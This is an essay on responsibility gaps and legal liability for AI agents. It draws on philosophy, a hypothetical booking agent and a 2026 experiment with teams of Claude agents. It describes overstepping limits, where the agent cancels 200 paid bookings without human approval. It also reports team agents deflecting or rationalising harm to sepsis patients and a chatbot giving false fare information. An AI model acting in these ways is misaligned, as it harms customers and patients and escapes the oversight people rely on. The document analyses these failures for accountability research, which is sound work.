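Laws can unintentionally strengthen this excuse. In 2016 the US Congress exempted some medical software from regulation if humans "independently review" the basis for its recommendations. The exemption makes sense if doctors have the time and information to disagree with those recommendations. If they don't, the manufacturer still avoids regulation, and the doctor has to explain any mistakes to the patient.

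## Responsibility gaps, and AI agents in chains and teams

A doctor who has to explain a program's mistake may say that nobody could have foreseen it, not even the people who built the program. If she is right, investigators could identify everyone who contributed and still find no one to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, in which a machine has done harm but no human had enough control over it, or knew enough about what it would do, to deserve blame.

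### Too many people, or nobody in control

The problem of many hands is easy to confuse with a responsibility gap, in which even a perfect investigation would find nobody responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann's *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* separates the two with the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized near the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had made mistakes too. This was a problem of many hands because several people were clearly responsible, but it was hard to work out who was responsible for what, and how much.

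The problem of many hands and the responsibility gap have different causes, even if many hands includes cases in which no individual is to blame, as van de Poel and colleagues think. Many hands comes from the number of people involved, and it arose on the ferry without any intelligent machine. A responsibility gap comes from a machine that people can't predict or control, and it can arise when only one person is involved. For example, a hobbyist who builds, trains and runs a gardening robot alone has nobody to share the blame with, but she may have no way of knowing that it will dig up her neighbour's gas pipe.

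### Matthias's argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) uses the example of a candle to explain how control passes from a manufacturer to an operator. If you burn your house down while using a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. An operating manual describes what a machine will do, though for a candle this is common knowledge. The operator can therefore decide how to use the machine, and accepts responsibility by switching it on. The manufacturer stays responsible if a flaw makes the machine do something else.

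Andreas Matthias, who had worked as a programmer before he took up robot ethics, thinks this arrangement breaks down for machines that learn. His argument is roughly this:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do.
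3. People often can't supervise such a machine either, because it has information they lack, works too fast, or would cost too much to watch.
4. Society won't give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

*Conclusion:* machines will do more and more harm for which it would be unjust to hold any human responsible.

One of his examples is AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999. He imagines an advanced version that experiments with its walking style, discovers that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child. Nobody programmed it to gallop, and the child's parents only switched it on. In another example, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but the lift learns by trial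 and error, so it has to make some errors along the way.

The second step doesn't quite fit the booking agent, because the weights of its language model stay the same while it runs. This matters less than it seems to, since nobody could have predicted the 200 cancellations by reading the weights. A more serious difficulty is how exact a prediction the first step requires. The developer did not foresee that the agent would cancel paid bookings, but it knew that the model sometimes acts on an ambiguous instruction when it should ask. If responsibility requires foreseeing the particular act, dog owners are hardly ever responsible for bites, but if foreseeing the general kind of act is enough, many learning machines are predictable enough for someone to be responsible.

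In a footnote, Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that this one will. That is true, but we seldom require a guarantee before we hold people responsible. In another footnote, he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He calls this a different point, but it has become his critics' main argument.

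### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several problems. They distinguish four:

- In a *culpability gap*, nobody deserves blame. A car with an automated driving system crashes, for instance, and no individual could have predicted or prevented it.
- In a *moral accountability gap*, people can't explain their own decisions to one another, like a doctor who can't tell a patient why her software produced its diagnosis.
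- In a *public accountability gap*, citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. Some American states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not explain its failures.
- In an *active responsibility gap*, people who make or use AI don't realise that preventing harm is their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it. An IT manager may sincerely believe that her product's effect on users' privacy is somebody else's concern.

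The list helps because a case can have one gap without the others. The booking case has little or no culpability gap, since the operations manager switched off the approval screen knowing that the agent could then cancel bookings unchecked. But it has a large moral accountability gap, because nobody can say with confidence why the model classed "pending" bookings as unpaid. It also has an active responsibility gap, because checking how the agent handled bank transfers was nobody's job. More explainable software might close the moral accountability gap, but not the active responsibility gap.

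Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that culpability gaps are older than AI, since the many hands in bureaucracies and companies already produced them. They think AI makes these gaps worse because it adds contributors and is hard to understand.

### The case against responsibility gaps

Some philosophers respond to Matthias by arguing that people can be at fault for deploying a system without knowing how it will behave. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* describes one who argues that people who choose to deploy a system they neither understand nor control are responsible for that reason, even if they don't meet all the usual requirements for responsibility. On this view, their ignorance is part of the fault and doesn't excuse them. For example, a company that lets a delivery robot loose in a school playground without knowing how it behaves around children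 is wrong to release it, even though nobody could have predicted which child it would hit, or when.

*The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) concludes that there are no responsibility gaps. It argues that either a harm is blameless, in which case nobody is missing who should be held responsible, or the blame falls indirectly on designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) calls the concept "incoherent" and proposes studying "control gaps" instead, which are differences between the control an agent has and the control it morally ought to have.

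This reply works well when somebody knew of the risk or should have, but less well when everyone took reasonable care. The sceptic then has to say that the harm was an accident, like the collapse of a bridge whose builders took every precaution. Simpson and Müller defend roughly this position, accepting some culpability gaps as long as the risk is as low as technology allows and doesn't fall unfairly on particular people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but nobody has settled what it means for AI. That seems right, but it is a reason to develop standards of care rather than to think the gap is permanent.

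People may still be angry about a harm even when it is correctly judged an accident. The philosopher John Danaher calls this a retribution gap, where people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. De Jong (2019) explains in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* that it is easier to decide who should pay for a robot's harm than who deserves blame for it.

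The sceptics are probably right about most commercial uses of AI agents, where a company chose to let the agent act and could have restricted it. Matthias has moved some way towards locating the problem in people with power, telling The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. But tracing blame to "the decision to deploy" assumes that somebody made that decision. The booking agent reached its final form through a developer's release, an integrator's design, a manager's change of setting and a finance department's new payment method. Anyone who answers Matthias by pointing to the people behind the machine therefore has to deal with the problem of many hands.

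### Who chooses and who can answer

The philosopher Sven Nyholm, to whom de Jong was replying, thinks of a self-driving car as a junior partner in a collaboration that humans lead. To find the humans most responsible, he asks who supervises the car, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands how it works. When someone drives an old car alone, the answer to nearly all of these questions is the driver.

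For the booking agent, the answers are different people and companies. The employee set the goal. The operations manager could restrict the agent or stop it. The travel company was best placed to watch it, though everyone had gone home. The integrator understood how the agent used its tools, and the developer partly understood the model.

de Jong argues that such people may not be collaborating with one another at all. A driver wants to reach the shop, while the car company chooses the route. Each has a partnership with the car, but they don't form a team. Identifying all of them therefore doesn't settle how to divide the blame, and small amounts of blame for everyone may not add up to what the harm seems to call for.

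AI researchers' definitions of an agent leave out accountability, which becomes a practical problem here. If a human clerk had decided that "pending" meant unpaid, her manager could have asked her why on Friday morning, and she could have answered for the decision. When an AI agent does the job, the software makes the decision, but only people can properly answer for it. This creates a responsibility gap, because none of those people made the decision. It is also a problem of many hands, because each of them can explain just one of the conditions that led to it.

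### The booking agent, one handover at a time

The table below shows what each party knew and how much of that reached the next party. It assumes the integrator delivered the approval screen without explaining why the developer had recommended human approval.

| Handover | What the first party knew | What the next one received |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to integrator | The model sometimes acts when it should ask | A warning, and advice to have a human approve steps that are hard to undo |
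| Integrator to travel company | Why the approval screen was there | A screen with an off switch |
| Payment provider to agent | A bank transfer can show as "pending" for three working days | The word "pending" |
| Finance department to operations manager and integrator | Customers were now paying by bank transfer | Nothing |
| Operations manager to employee | The approval screen was off | Nothing |
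| Employee to agent | She meant drafts and expired quotes | The words "dead bookings" |
| Agent to customers | The payment tool had listed their bookings as "pending" | An email at four in the morning |

To foresee the cancellations, someone had to know that "pending" could mean paid, that the company accepted bank transfers, and that nobody was checking the agent's work. The payment provider knew the first fact, the finance department the second and the operations manager the third. Nobody had put all three together, so nobody decided to cancel paid bookings. The manager has less of an excuse than the others, because he knew the fact that should have worried him most and could have asked his colleagues for one of the other two facts.

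Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, writes that investigators also have to establish who did what *when*, and that there are "many things" to trace as well as many hands. In this case the things include a label, a switch and a log. The screen went off before the company began accepting bank transfers, so a manager who checked the agent's record between those two events might have found nothing wrong. Coeckelbergh adds that the parties may have an interest in misdescribing what they did, which is easier when nobody else recorded it.

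He also thinks that the people affected are owed explanations and can demand reasons, so explanations aren't only a way to establish what the people in charge knew. By that standard, the last row of the table is a failure in itself, even if investigators eventually reconstruct all the others.

### When agents delegate to agents

Now suppose the integrator replaces the booking agent with a team of agents. A coordinating agent receives the employee's instruction and divides it among three sub-agents. It asks the first to list all unpaid bookings, the second to cancel everything on the list, and the third to email the customers.

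The first sub-agent finds 200 bookings marked "pending", classes them as unpaid and returns their reference numbers under the heading "unpaid". The second cancels them and writes in its log that they were unpaid, which matches what it received. The third tells the customers that their bookings have lapsed. The coordinator had changed "dead" to "unpaid", and the first sub-agent changed "pending" to "unpaid", so the agent that cancelled the bookings received neither original word. If the first sub-agent didn't keep the payment tool's reply, an engineer may be unable to recover it a week later, because the transfers will have arrived and the tool will list the bookings as paid.

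The limits of a person's authority can get lost in the same way. The employee may have had permission to delete drafts but not to cancel confirmed bookings. The second sub-agent uses its own login, which allows both, and the list doesn't show what the employee was entitled to ask for.

Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, describes three problems of this kind: decisions are spread across several agents, the evidence about them ends up in separate places, and it becomes unclear who was responsible for each step. He lists six kinds of record that an investigator needs: the context of a decision, the logic behind it, what passed between systems, signs of the decision's quality, any human override, and the timing. He judges that a program that follows fixed rules can fully supply five of the six, while a system of AI agents can fully supply none.

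The score of zero comes from Solozobov's own analysis, not from tests of working systems, and it seems too pessimistic. The integrator could require every sub-agent to pass on the original instruction and the payment tool's exact reply. This would take some storage, but it would have preserved both lost words. An investigator would then know which agent classed "pending" as unpaid, though not why the model did so.

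Whether anyone can impose such a rule depends on who controls the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three settings. If one organisation governs every agent, it can change them. If several organisations share a platform, they have to agree on rules. On the open internet, there may be no common authority. In the travel company's case, the integrator could quickly fix its own three sub-agents. If the payment provider ran the first one, the integrator would need the provider's consent. If unknown agents bought up the cancelled rooms within seconds, no single company could make them wait.

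### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, use a theorem to argue that better records can't solve the problem, even in principle, when agents are sufficiently autonomous. They model people and AI agents as a network in which an arrow runs from one member to another if the first influences the second. The theorem concerns loops that contain at least one human and one AI agent. In their hospital example, a diagnostic program influences a treatment program, which advises a physician, whose updates go back to the diagnostic program.

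Each AI agent receives two scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy measures how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy measures how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Multiplying the two gives its compound autonomy. In the hospital, this is 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255 for the diagnostic program and 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175 for the treatment program. The analysis uses the lowest score in the loop, here 0.175.

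When the loop produces an outcome, somebody has to divide responsibility for it into shares. AI agents can receive shares as well as people. Tibebu and Shemtaga ask four things of a fair division:

- *Attributability:* only those who had a causal effect on the outcome get a share.
- *Foreseeability:* nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome, given what they did and knew.
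- *Non-vacuity:* at least one share is above some minimum, so that responsibility isn't spread too thinly to matter.
- *Completeness:* the shares add up to 1.

Let *a* be the lowest compound autonomy and *n* the number of members in the smallest such loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can predict its outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*, because part of what the AI agents do depends on beliefs that nobody else can see. By the foreseeability condition, no share can then exceed 1 − *a*, so all the shares together come to at most *n*(1 − *a*). They can't add up to 1 if this number is below 1, which happens when

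*a* > 1 − 1/*n*.

This threshold, the "accountability horizon", is 1/2 for a loop of two members, 2/3 for a loop of three and 0.9 for a loop of ten. A network without loops has no threshold. In a loop of three with a compound autonomy of 0.7, each member's share of the responsibility is at most 0.3, so the shares add up to at most 0.9 and at least a tenth of the responsibility can't be assigned to any member. The hospital is far below its threshold, but an imaginary group of traders and trading programs, with a compound autonomy of 0.621, is close to its own. Audits don't help unless they make the agents less autonomous.

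The proof has a gap because the step that the theorem depends on leaves out how likely an outcome was to begin with. Suppose a trading agent loses money on 95% of days. A trader can predict a loss with 95% confidence while knowing nothing about the agent's beliefs. The agent's independence limits how much the trader's own information improves her prediction, but it doesn't limit how likely the loss already was. A related formula in the paper's appendix does include this prior likelihood. Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 random networks, and the results agreed perfectly with the theorem. This agreement was almost guaranteed, because the program calculated the unassigned responsibility from the theorem's own formula. They acknowledge that the simulations test only the model's consistency.

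Even if someone repaired the proof, the foreseeability condition would be hard to accept. If each of ten people at fault for the ferry disaster could have foreseen a 1% chance that the ship would capsize, their shares could total at most 10%. At least 90% of the responsibility would be unassigned, even though no AI was involved. Most serious accidents are unlikely beforehand, so the condition makes it impossible to divide responsibility completely for many of them. It also rewards ignorance, because the less a company finds out about its agent, the less responsibility it can be assigned. The sceptics about responsibility gaps would reject this, since they think that deploying something you don't understand makes you more responsible.

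A critic could also drop completeness. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1, and it isn't obvious why they should. Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that requiring a smaller total only moves the threshold. If the shares had to add up to 0.5, for example, the threshold for a loop of three would rise from 0.67 to 0.83. They also point out that the impossibility disappears if a whole group can bear responsibility together, as in some Confucian and African ethical traditions, and suggest assigning shares to coalitions.

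The theorem is about dividing responsibility, which accountability in Bovens's sense doesn't require. A regulator can question all three members of a loop and impose consequences on each without deciding how much of the responsibility each one bears. The horizon also doesn't explain what went wrong at the travel company. On the night of the cancellations, the agent received an instruction and acted on it, and nothing went back to a human until it was too late. There was no loop, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fair division. An approval screen would have created a loop if the agent had adjusted its list whenever the staff rejected a cancellation. The manager made the agent more dangerous by switching the screen off, but in this model he also moved it into the class of systems for which a fair division is always possible.

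### An experiment with teams of agents

Besides losing information, agents might take less care when they work together, so that a team does harm nobody in it chose. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tested whether agents do take less care in teams by giving the same programming tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, and the team had no adversaries or conflicting orders. The researchers used five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

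In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test group had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, and even if the other 73 were discharged, the average cost would be $1,445. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how much of each to give up.

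In the other task, they built a program to recommend 50 news articles. It was supposed to attract at least five million views, with no more than 5% misinformation. These goals were also incompatible, because most of the popular articles were false.

The table gives the difference between the team's safety score and the single agent's, in percentage points. For sepsis, the score is the proportion of cases caught. For news, it is the proportion of recommendations that were not misinformation.

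| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |

The teams did worse on safety every time, but the size of the gap varied widely. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a company can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a good result on one task will hold for another.

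To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. The model also recorded whether an agent had deflected the problem by saying that someone else should fix it, or rationalised it by arguing that it didn't need fixing. It had to support each finding with a quotation. With Mythos Preview, for example, teams tested the whole program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to act when they noticed it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility.

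On the sepsis task, diffusion seems to explain most of the gap. A single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, averaged over the models. Once the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, only 4 points of the gap remained. On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the gap only from 12 points to 10, so something else must have caused most of it. The sepsis result isn't conclusive, because the researchers assigned the team structures at random but could only observe how the agents behaved within them.

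A team with a lower safety score didn't necessarily write a worse program, since it usually saved more money or attracted more views. The study shows that teams gave up more safety than single agents when it was impossible to meet both goals. Teams might do better on tasks where both goals are achievable.

### What helped the teams

Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Having coders review one another's code didn't consistently close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Neither did requiring coders to report concerns to the project manager, or telling all eight that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task.

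In the best remedy, the project manager wrote a document setting out what safety required of the whole system and made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On average, this raised the sepsis score by 32 points over an ordinary team's, more than enough to match a single agent's. On the news task it added about 8 points, roughly two-thirds of the gap between an ordinary team and a single agent. A safety lead without the document added 26 points on sepsis but fewer than 2 on news.

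The researchers found a similar pattern when teams wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with activities such as evading sanctions or predatory lending. With Opus 4.1, teams wrote proposals that were less ethical than a single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's. All the agents in the study were Claude models, and a Claude model graded these proposals against Anthropic's own principles for Claude, so it would be useful to repeat the work with other companies' models.

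### Whether agents and people share responsibility in the same sense

Srinivasan and colleagues took the phrase "diffusion of responsibility" from research on people, including a well-known 1968 study of bystanders in emergencies. A witness may fail to help because he is sure someone else present will, or because he expects to share the blame if nobody does.

The agents' behaviour looks similar, and some of the excuses in the transcripts resemble those people make at work, but there may be a simpler explanation. Developers train models to follow instructions closely, and each coder had instructions to build one part of the program. The coders neglected the work of looking after the whole system, but an agent that stays within its part may just be doing what it was told, which Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge is often sensible. Nobody in the experiment was going to question the coders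 afterwards, so there is little reason to think that they were avoiding blame.

"Responsibility" here therefore means something close to having a job to do. Lauwaert and Oimann call this role responsibility, and they think it always brings moral responsibility with it, because someone who neglects a duty is open to blame. An AI agent serving as safety lead seems to be a counterexample. It has a role and can neglect it, but they also hold that blaming a current AI system would be absurd, since other people's reactions can't affect it. They could reply that software has only a function, not a duty, but then "responsibility" is a metaphor in these experiments.

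The finding is still useful, because a well-defined function can prevent harm. It also resembles Thompson's proposal to name an overseer before anything goes wrong. A human overseer may catch a mistake, and if she doesn't, others can ask her why. A safety agent offers only the chance of catching it. If the travel company had assigned one agent to check every cancellation against its bank records, that agent might well have saved all 200 bookings. But if the agent had failed, the customers would still have needed a person to question, and the company would have had to appoint that person separately.

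## Who answers in law and in practice

If the customers who lost their rooms go to court, the judge will ask narrow questions, such as whether the travel company had promised them a room and whether somebody failed to take reasonable care. The judge won't have to decide whether the booking agent is really an agent, or whether anyone deserves moral blame for all 200 cancellations. The defendants will be people or companies, because a court can order them to pay. The customers could bring several kinds of claim, and not all of them would be against the same defendant.

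### Treating the software as a legal agent

Under the law of agency, a human agent can bind the principal in two main ways. He has actual authority to do what the principal has led him to believe he may do, and apparent authority to do what the principal has led other people to believe he may do. Suppose the travel company employs a clerk to deal with hotels and privately tells him never to cancel a paid booking, but he cancels one anyway. He had no actual authority to cancel, but the hotel has dealt with him for years and has no reason to doubt him, so the cancellation binds the company. The company can then claim its loss from the clerk, because he broke his duty to it.

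The hotels that resold 60 rooms are in much the same position as the hotel in this example, since the cancellations reached them in the usual way. A court can protect them without treating the software as an agent. According to the Restatement comment quoted in *Governing AI Agents*, computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On that view, the company itself cancelled the bookings, just as if it had posted a letter. But unlike the clerk, the software owes the company no duty and has no money, and the company can't sue it.

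The missing duties might have prevented the harm. Under the Restatement, an agent must sometimes ask what the principal wants, and must pass on facts the principal would want to know. A clerk told to clear out the dead bookings who found 200 marked "pending" should probably have checked with someone first. Kolt recommends such duties as a guide for designing and regulating AI agents, and does not argue that agency law already applies to the software. The duties are hard to apply even as a guide. For instance, a rule that an AI agent must disclose the information it has requires a way to establish what that information is, and researchers are still working on that.

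Not every lawyer accepts the Restatement's position. Kolt points out that the comment describes the law only "at present" and cites a single article. Some scholars think agency law suits AI agents rather well, because it already deals with agents who have discretion and sometimes depart from their instructions. Others would apply it more readily the more autonomous a system is. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar, thinks greater autonomy makes agency law less suitable, because a principal isn't liable for what an agent does outside its actual or apparent authority. The owner would therefore escape liability just when the software had done something nobody asked for.

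Kolt warns that a naive use of agency law could worsen the problem of many hands. A principal's liability for an agent's wrong depends partly on how much control the principal has. Kolt quotes another lawyer, Matthew Oliver, who worried that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Under that rule, switching off the approval screen would have helped the travel company in court. The integrator and the developer could also point to the agent's autonomy, which would make the software another party for everyone else to blame.

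The warning is fair, but only about the naive version. The Restatement also makes principals liable for negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent, and a manager who removes the only check on an agent has arguably supervised it badly. Kolt would rather allocate liability by asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. For the cancelled bookings, the answer to the first question is the travel company. The answer to the second may well be the developer, which is probably the richest party, though it had warned about this kind of mistake. It isn't obvious how to weigh the two answers.

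Agency law works better when the agent is a company. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed a claim that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employer's agent. The court did not decide whether Workday was liable. The claim didn't require treating the software as an agent, because Workday itself could be the agent.

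AI agents also take standing instructions from more people than human agents do. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that an ordinary agency relationship has two parties, while an AI agent has "a third person in the room", the developer, whose background instructions apply to every request. The booking agent had a fourth party, the integrator, and the employee had never seen the instructions her request was added to.

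### Employers and carelessness

Vicarious liability seems to have the same gap, because if software can't commit a legal wrong, there is no wrong for its owner to be liable for. Some scholars would extend the rule by analogy. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt quotes, say that people shouldn't be able to get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent". That seems right, because the travel company would have had to answer for a careless clerk who cancelled 200 paid bookings, and it would be odd if the company could escape liability by replacing him with a program.

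The analogy may not be needed in the booking case, though. The operations manager is an employee who switched off the approval screen as part of his job. If that was careless, the company is vicariously liable for *his* carelessness, whatever the software's legal status. The same applies to the finance department's silence and the integrator's testing. Most commercial AI agents will involve a decision by some employee. The analogy matters when all the employees involved took reasonable care and the software still did something that would have been careless if a clerk had done it.

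To win a negligence claim, the customers have to show that someone owed them a duty of care, broke it, and caused them foreseeable harm by doing so. The manager will say that nobody could have foreseen the agent misreading the word "pending". Blycha and colleagues think this kind of defence should fail, because the law requires people to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. One case they cite is *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963). Workmen had left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it, and an eight-year-old boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The boy won because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not.

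By that standard, the manager only had to foresee that an unchecked agent might cancel bookings it shouldn't. Blycha and colleagues add that a company ought to know about the risk because so many agents have publicly exceeded their instructions. They also think directors can't plead ignorance of agents that staff use without permission, because such use is now widespread.

This is also a practical answer to Matthias, whose argument for a responsibility gap depended on how precisely people must be able to predict a machine's behaviour. Courts have used a fairly loose standard for decades. Kolt is less sure that foreseeability is the right test for systems whose behaviour is so unpredictable. Agents will sometimes cause a kind of harm that nobody had thought of, though the cancellations are not an example.

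The other parties have better defences than the manager. The developer and the payment provider had both put the relevant facts in writing, and the employee reasonably believed that somebody would check. The integrator's defence is weaker than theirs, because it built the approval screen but didn't explain the danger of switching it off.

Negligence has another drawback for these customers because they lost money and holidays but nobody was hurt. Courts in common-law countries are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss caused by a stranger's carelessness, and the customers had never dealt with the integrator or the developer. Their best claim is probably for breach of contract against the travel company. If their contract promised them rooms, the company broke it, regardless of whether the manager, the employee or the software was at fault. The company can then claim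 against the integrator under the contract between them, and the integrator can do the same against the developer. If a clause excluding liability blocks one of these claims, the party that would have made the claim bears the loss.

### Defective products

Under product liability law, a person injured by a defective product can usually claim against the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. Lawyers have long argued about whether software counts as a product. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, settles the question there by including software and AI systems. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

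The new directive addresses some of the difficulties AI causes. Judges deciding whether a product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold. The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable along with the manufacturer of the whole product. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it will presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. Under rules like these, patients injured by the Therac-25 would not have had to find the software counter that went back to zero in order to prove the machine was defective.

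But the directive would do almost nothing for the travel company's customers. It compensates people for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not for financial loss alone. A customer who had to pay for a second hotel room would have no claim under it, though someone whose hand was crushed by a lift that the same agent controlled would have a strong one.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims that somebody was at fault. In some cases a court would have presumed that the defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output, the step that victims are least able to prove. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People in the EU seeking compensation for a careless use of AI therefore still rely on national law, which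 differs between the 27 member states.

The EU's AI Act sets rules for companies to follow before anything goes wrong, but gives victims no right to compensation. It places duties on companies along the supply chain. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to give firms that build on their models documentation of what the models can and can't do. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, suppliers of components must agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide. A business that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the original provider's duties. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in many cases until December 2027.

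The delay doesn't affect the booking agent, because cancelling hotel rooms isn't a high-risk use. Only the duty to document the model would apply, and it covers the handover from the developer to the integrator, where the warning did arrive. These rules don't cover the information that was lost later, between the integrator, the finance department, the manager and the employee.

### Collecting everything from one defendant

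Even if the customers get past the obstacles to a negligence claim and the court finds several companies liable for the same loss, they still have to collect the money. If liability is *several*, each company pays only its own share. If it is *joint and several*, the customers can collect the whole amount from any one company, which then has to recover what it can from the others.

In the case of the 60 customers whose replacement rooms cost $18,000, a court might put 50% of the fault on the travel company, 30% on the integrator and 20% on the developer. If the integrator has gone bankrupt, under several liability the customers get $9,000 from the travel company and $3,600 from the developer, and lose the other $5,400. Under joint and several liability, they can instead collect all $18,000 from the travel company, which can claim $3,600 back from the developer. The two solvent companies are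 then left to cover the integrator's $5,400 between them.

Joint and several liability is the law's most direct answer to the problem of many hands. Victims need to find only one contributor who is liable and can pay. The court may still have to divide the fault among the contributors, but victims don't have to wait for that or suffer if the division is wrong. The new Product Liability Directive uses the same rule when several businesses are liable for the same damage.

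Joint and several liability can be hard on a rich defendant who was barely at fault. If the developer were 5% at fault and the other companies were both bankrupt, the developer would pay all the damages. Many American states have restricted the rule for this reason. California, for example, keeps it for economic losses such as hotel bills, but makes each defendant pay only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. There is a case for the unrestricted rule when the loss would otherwise fall on a victim who had no fault. The rule also gives a large developer a reason to care about who builds on its models and whether they are insured.

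The rule can't help when nobody is liable, because it only distributes liability that some other rule has established. Legislators could fill that gap with strict liability, as Nissenbaum wanted. Blycha and colleagues call strict liability for whoever deploys an AI agent an open legal question, and they warn that companies may be unable to use agents if they can't insure against that liability. Even when the rule applies, the customers may get their money without getting an explanation.

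### The defence that the machine did it

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The real policy, stated on another page of the website, didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

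Moffatt took the claim to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. In February 2024 it held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Blycha and colleagues cite the case as an example of a company failing to shift responsibility to its software. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but few judges seem likely to find the argument more convincing.

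Under California's AB 316, a law in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule would cover nearly everyone in the booking case, including the developer, the integrator and the travel company.

The companies would keep most of their other defences. Under AB 316, a defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was also at fault, so the companies could still blame one another. The integrator couldn't say "the agent did it", but it could say "we had no way of knowing that they would start taking bank transfers", which is a better argument.

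This defence is the clearest example of what critics of the word "agent" have warned about. Timaite and Castelle argue that talk of increasingly agentic AI is convenient for companies that may later want to avoid blame for what they sell. They cite the sociologist Monica Casper, who argued in 1994 that attributing agency to nonhumans can deflect attention from the people in charge. Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist, also fears, in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, that making AI systems legal persons would allow "responsibility laundering", in which people say that the bot did it and not them.

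The motive is plausible, but there isn't much evidence that companies act on it. Timaite and Castelle themselves write of a "potential incentive". Air Canada did try something like the defence, but one airline's argument in a small-claims case, about a chatbot that nobody was marketing as an autonomous agent, doesn't show what AI companies are planning. AB 316 shows that legislators were worried about the defence, not that defendants were using it. There is also some evidence against the claim. In their 2023 white paper for OpenAI, Shavit and colleagues wrote that at least one human entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agentic system causes, although a company can publish that view and still have its lawyers argue the opposite.

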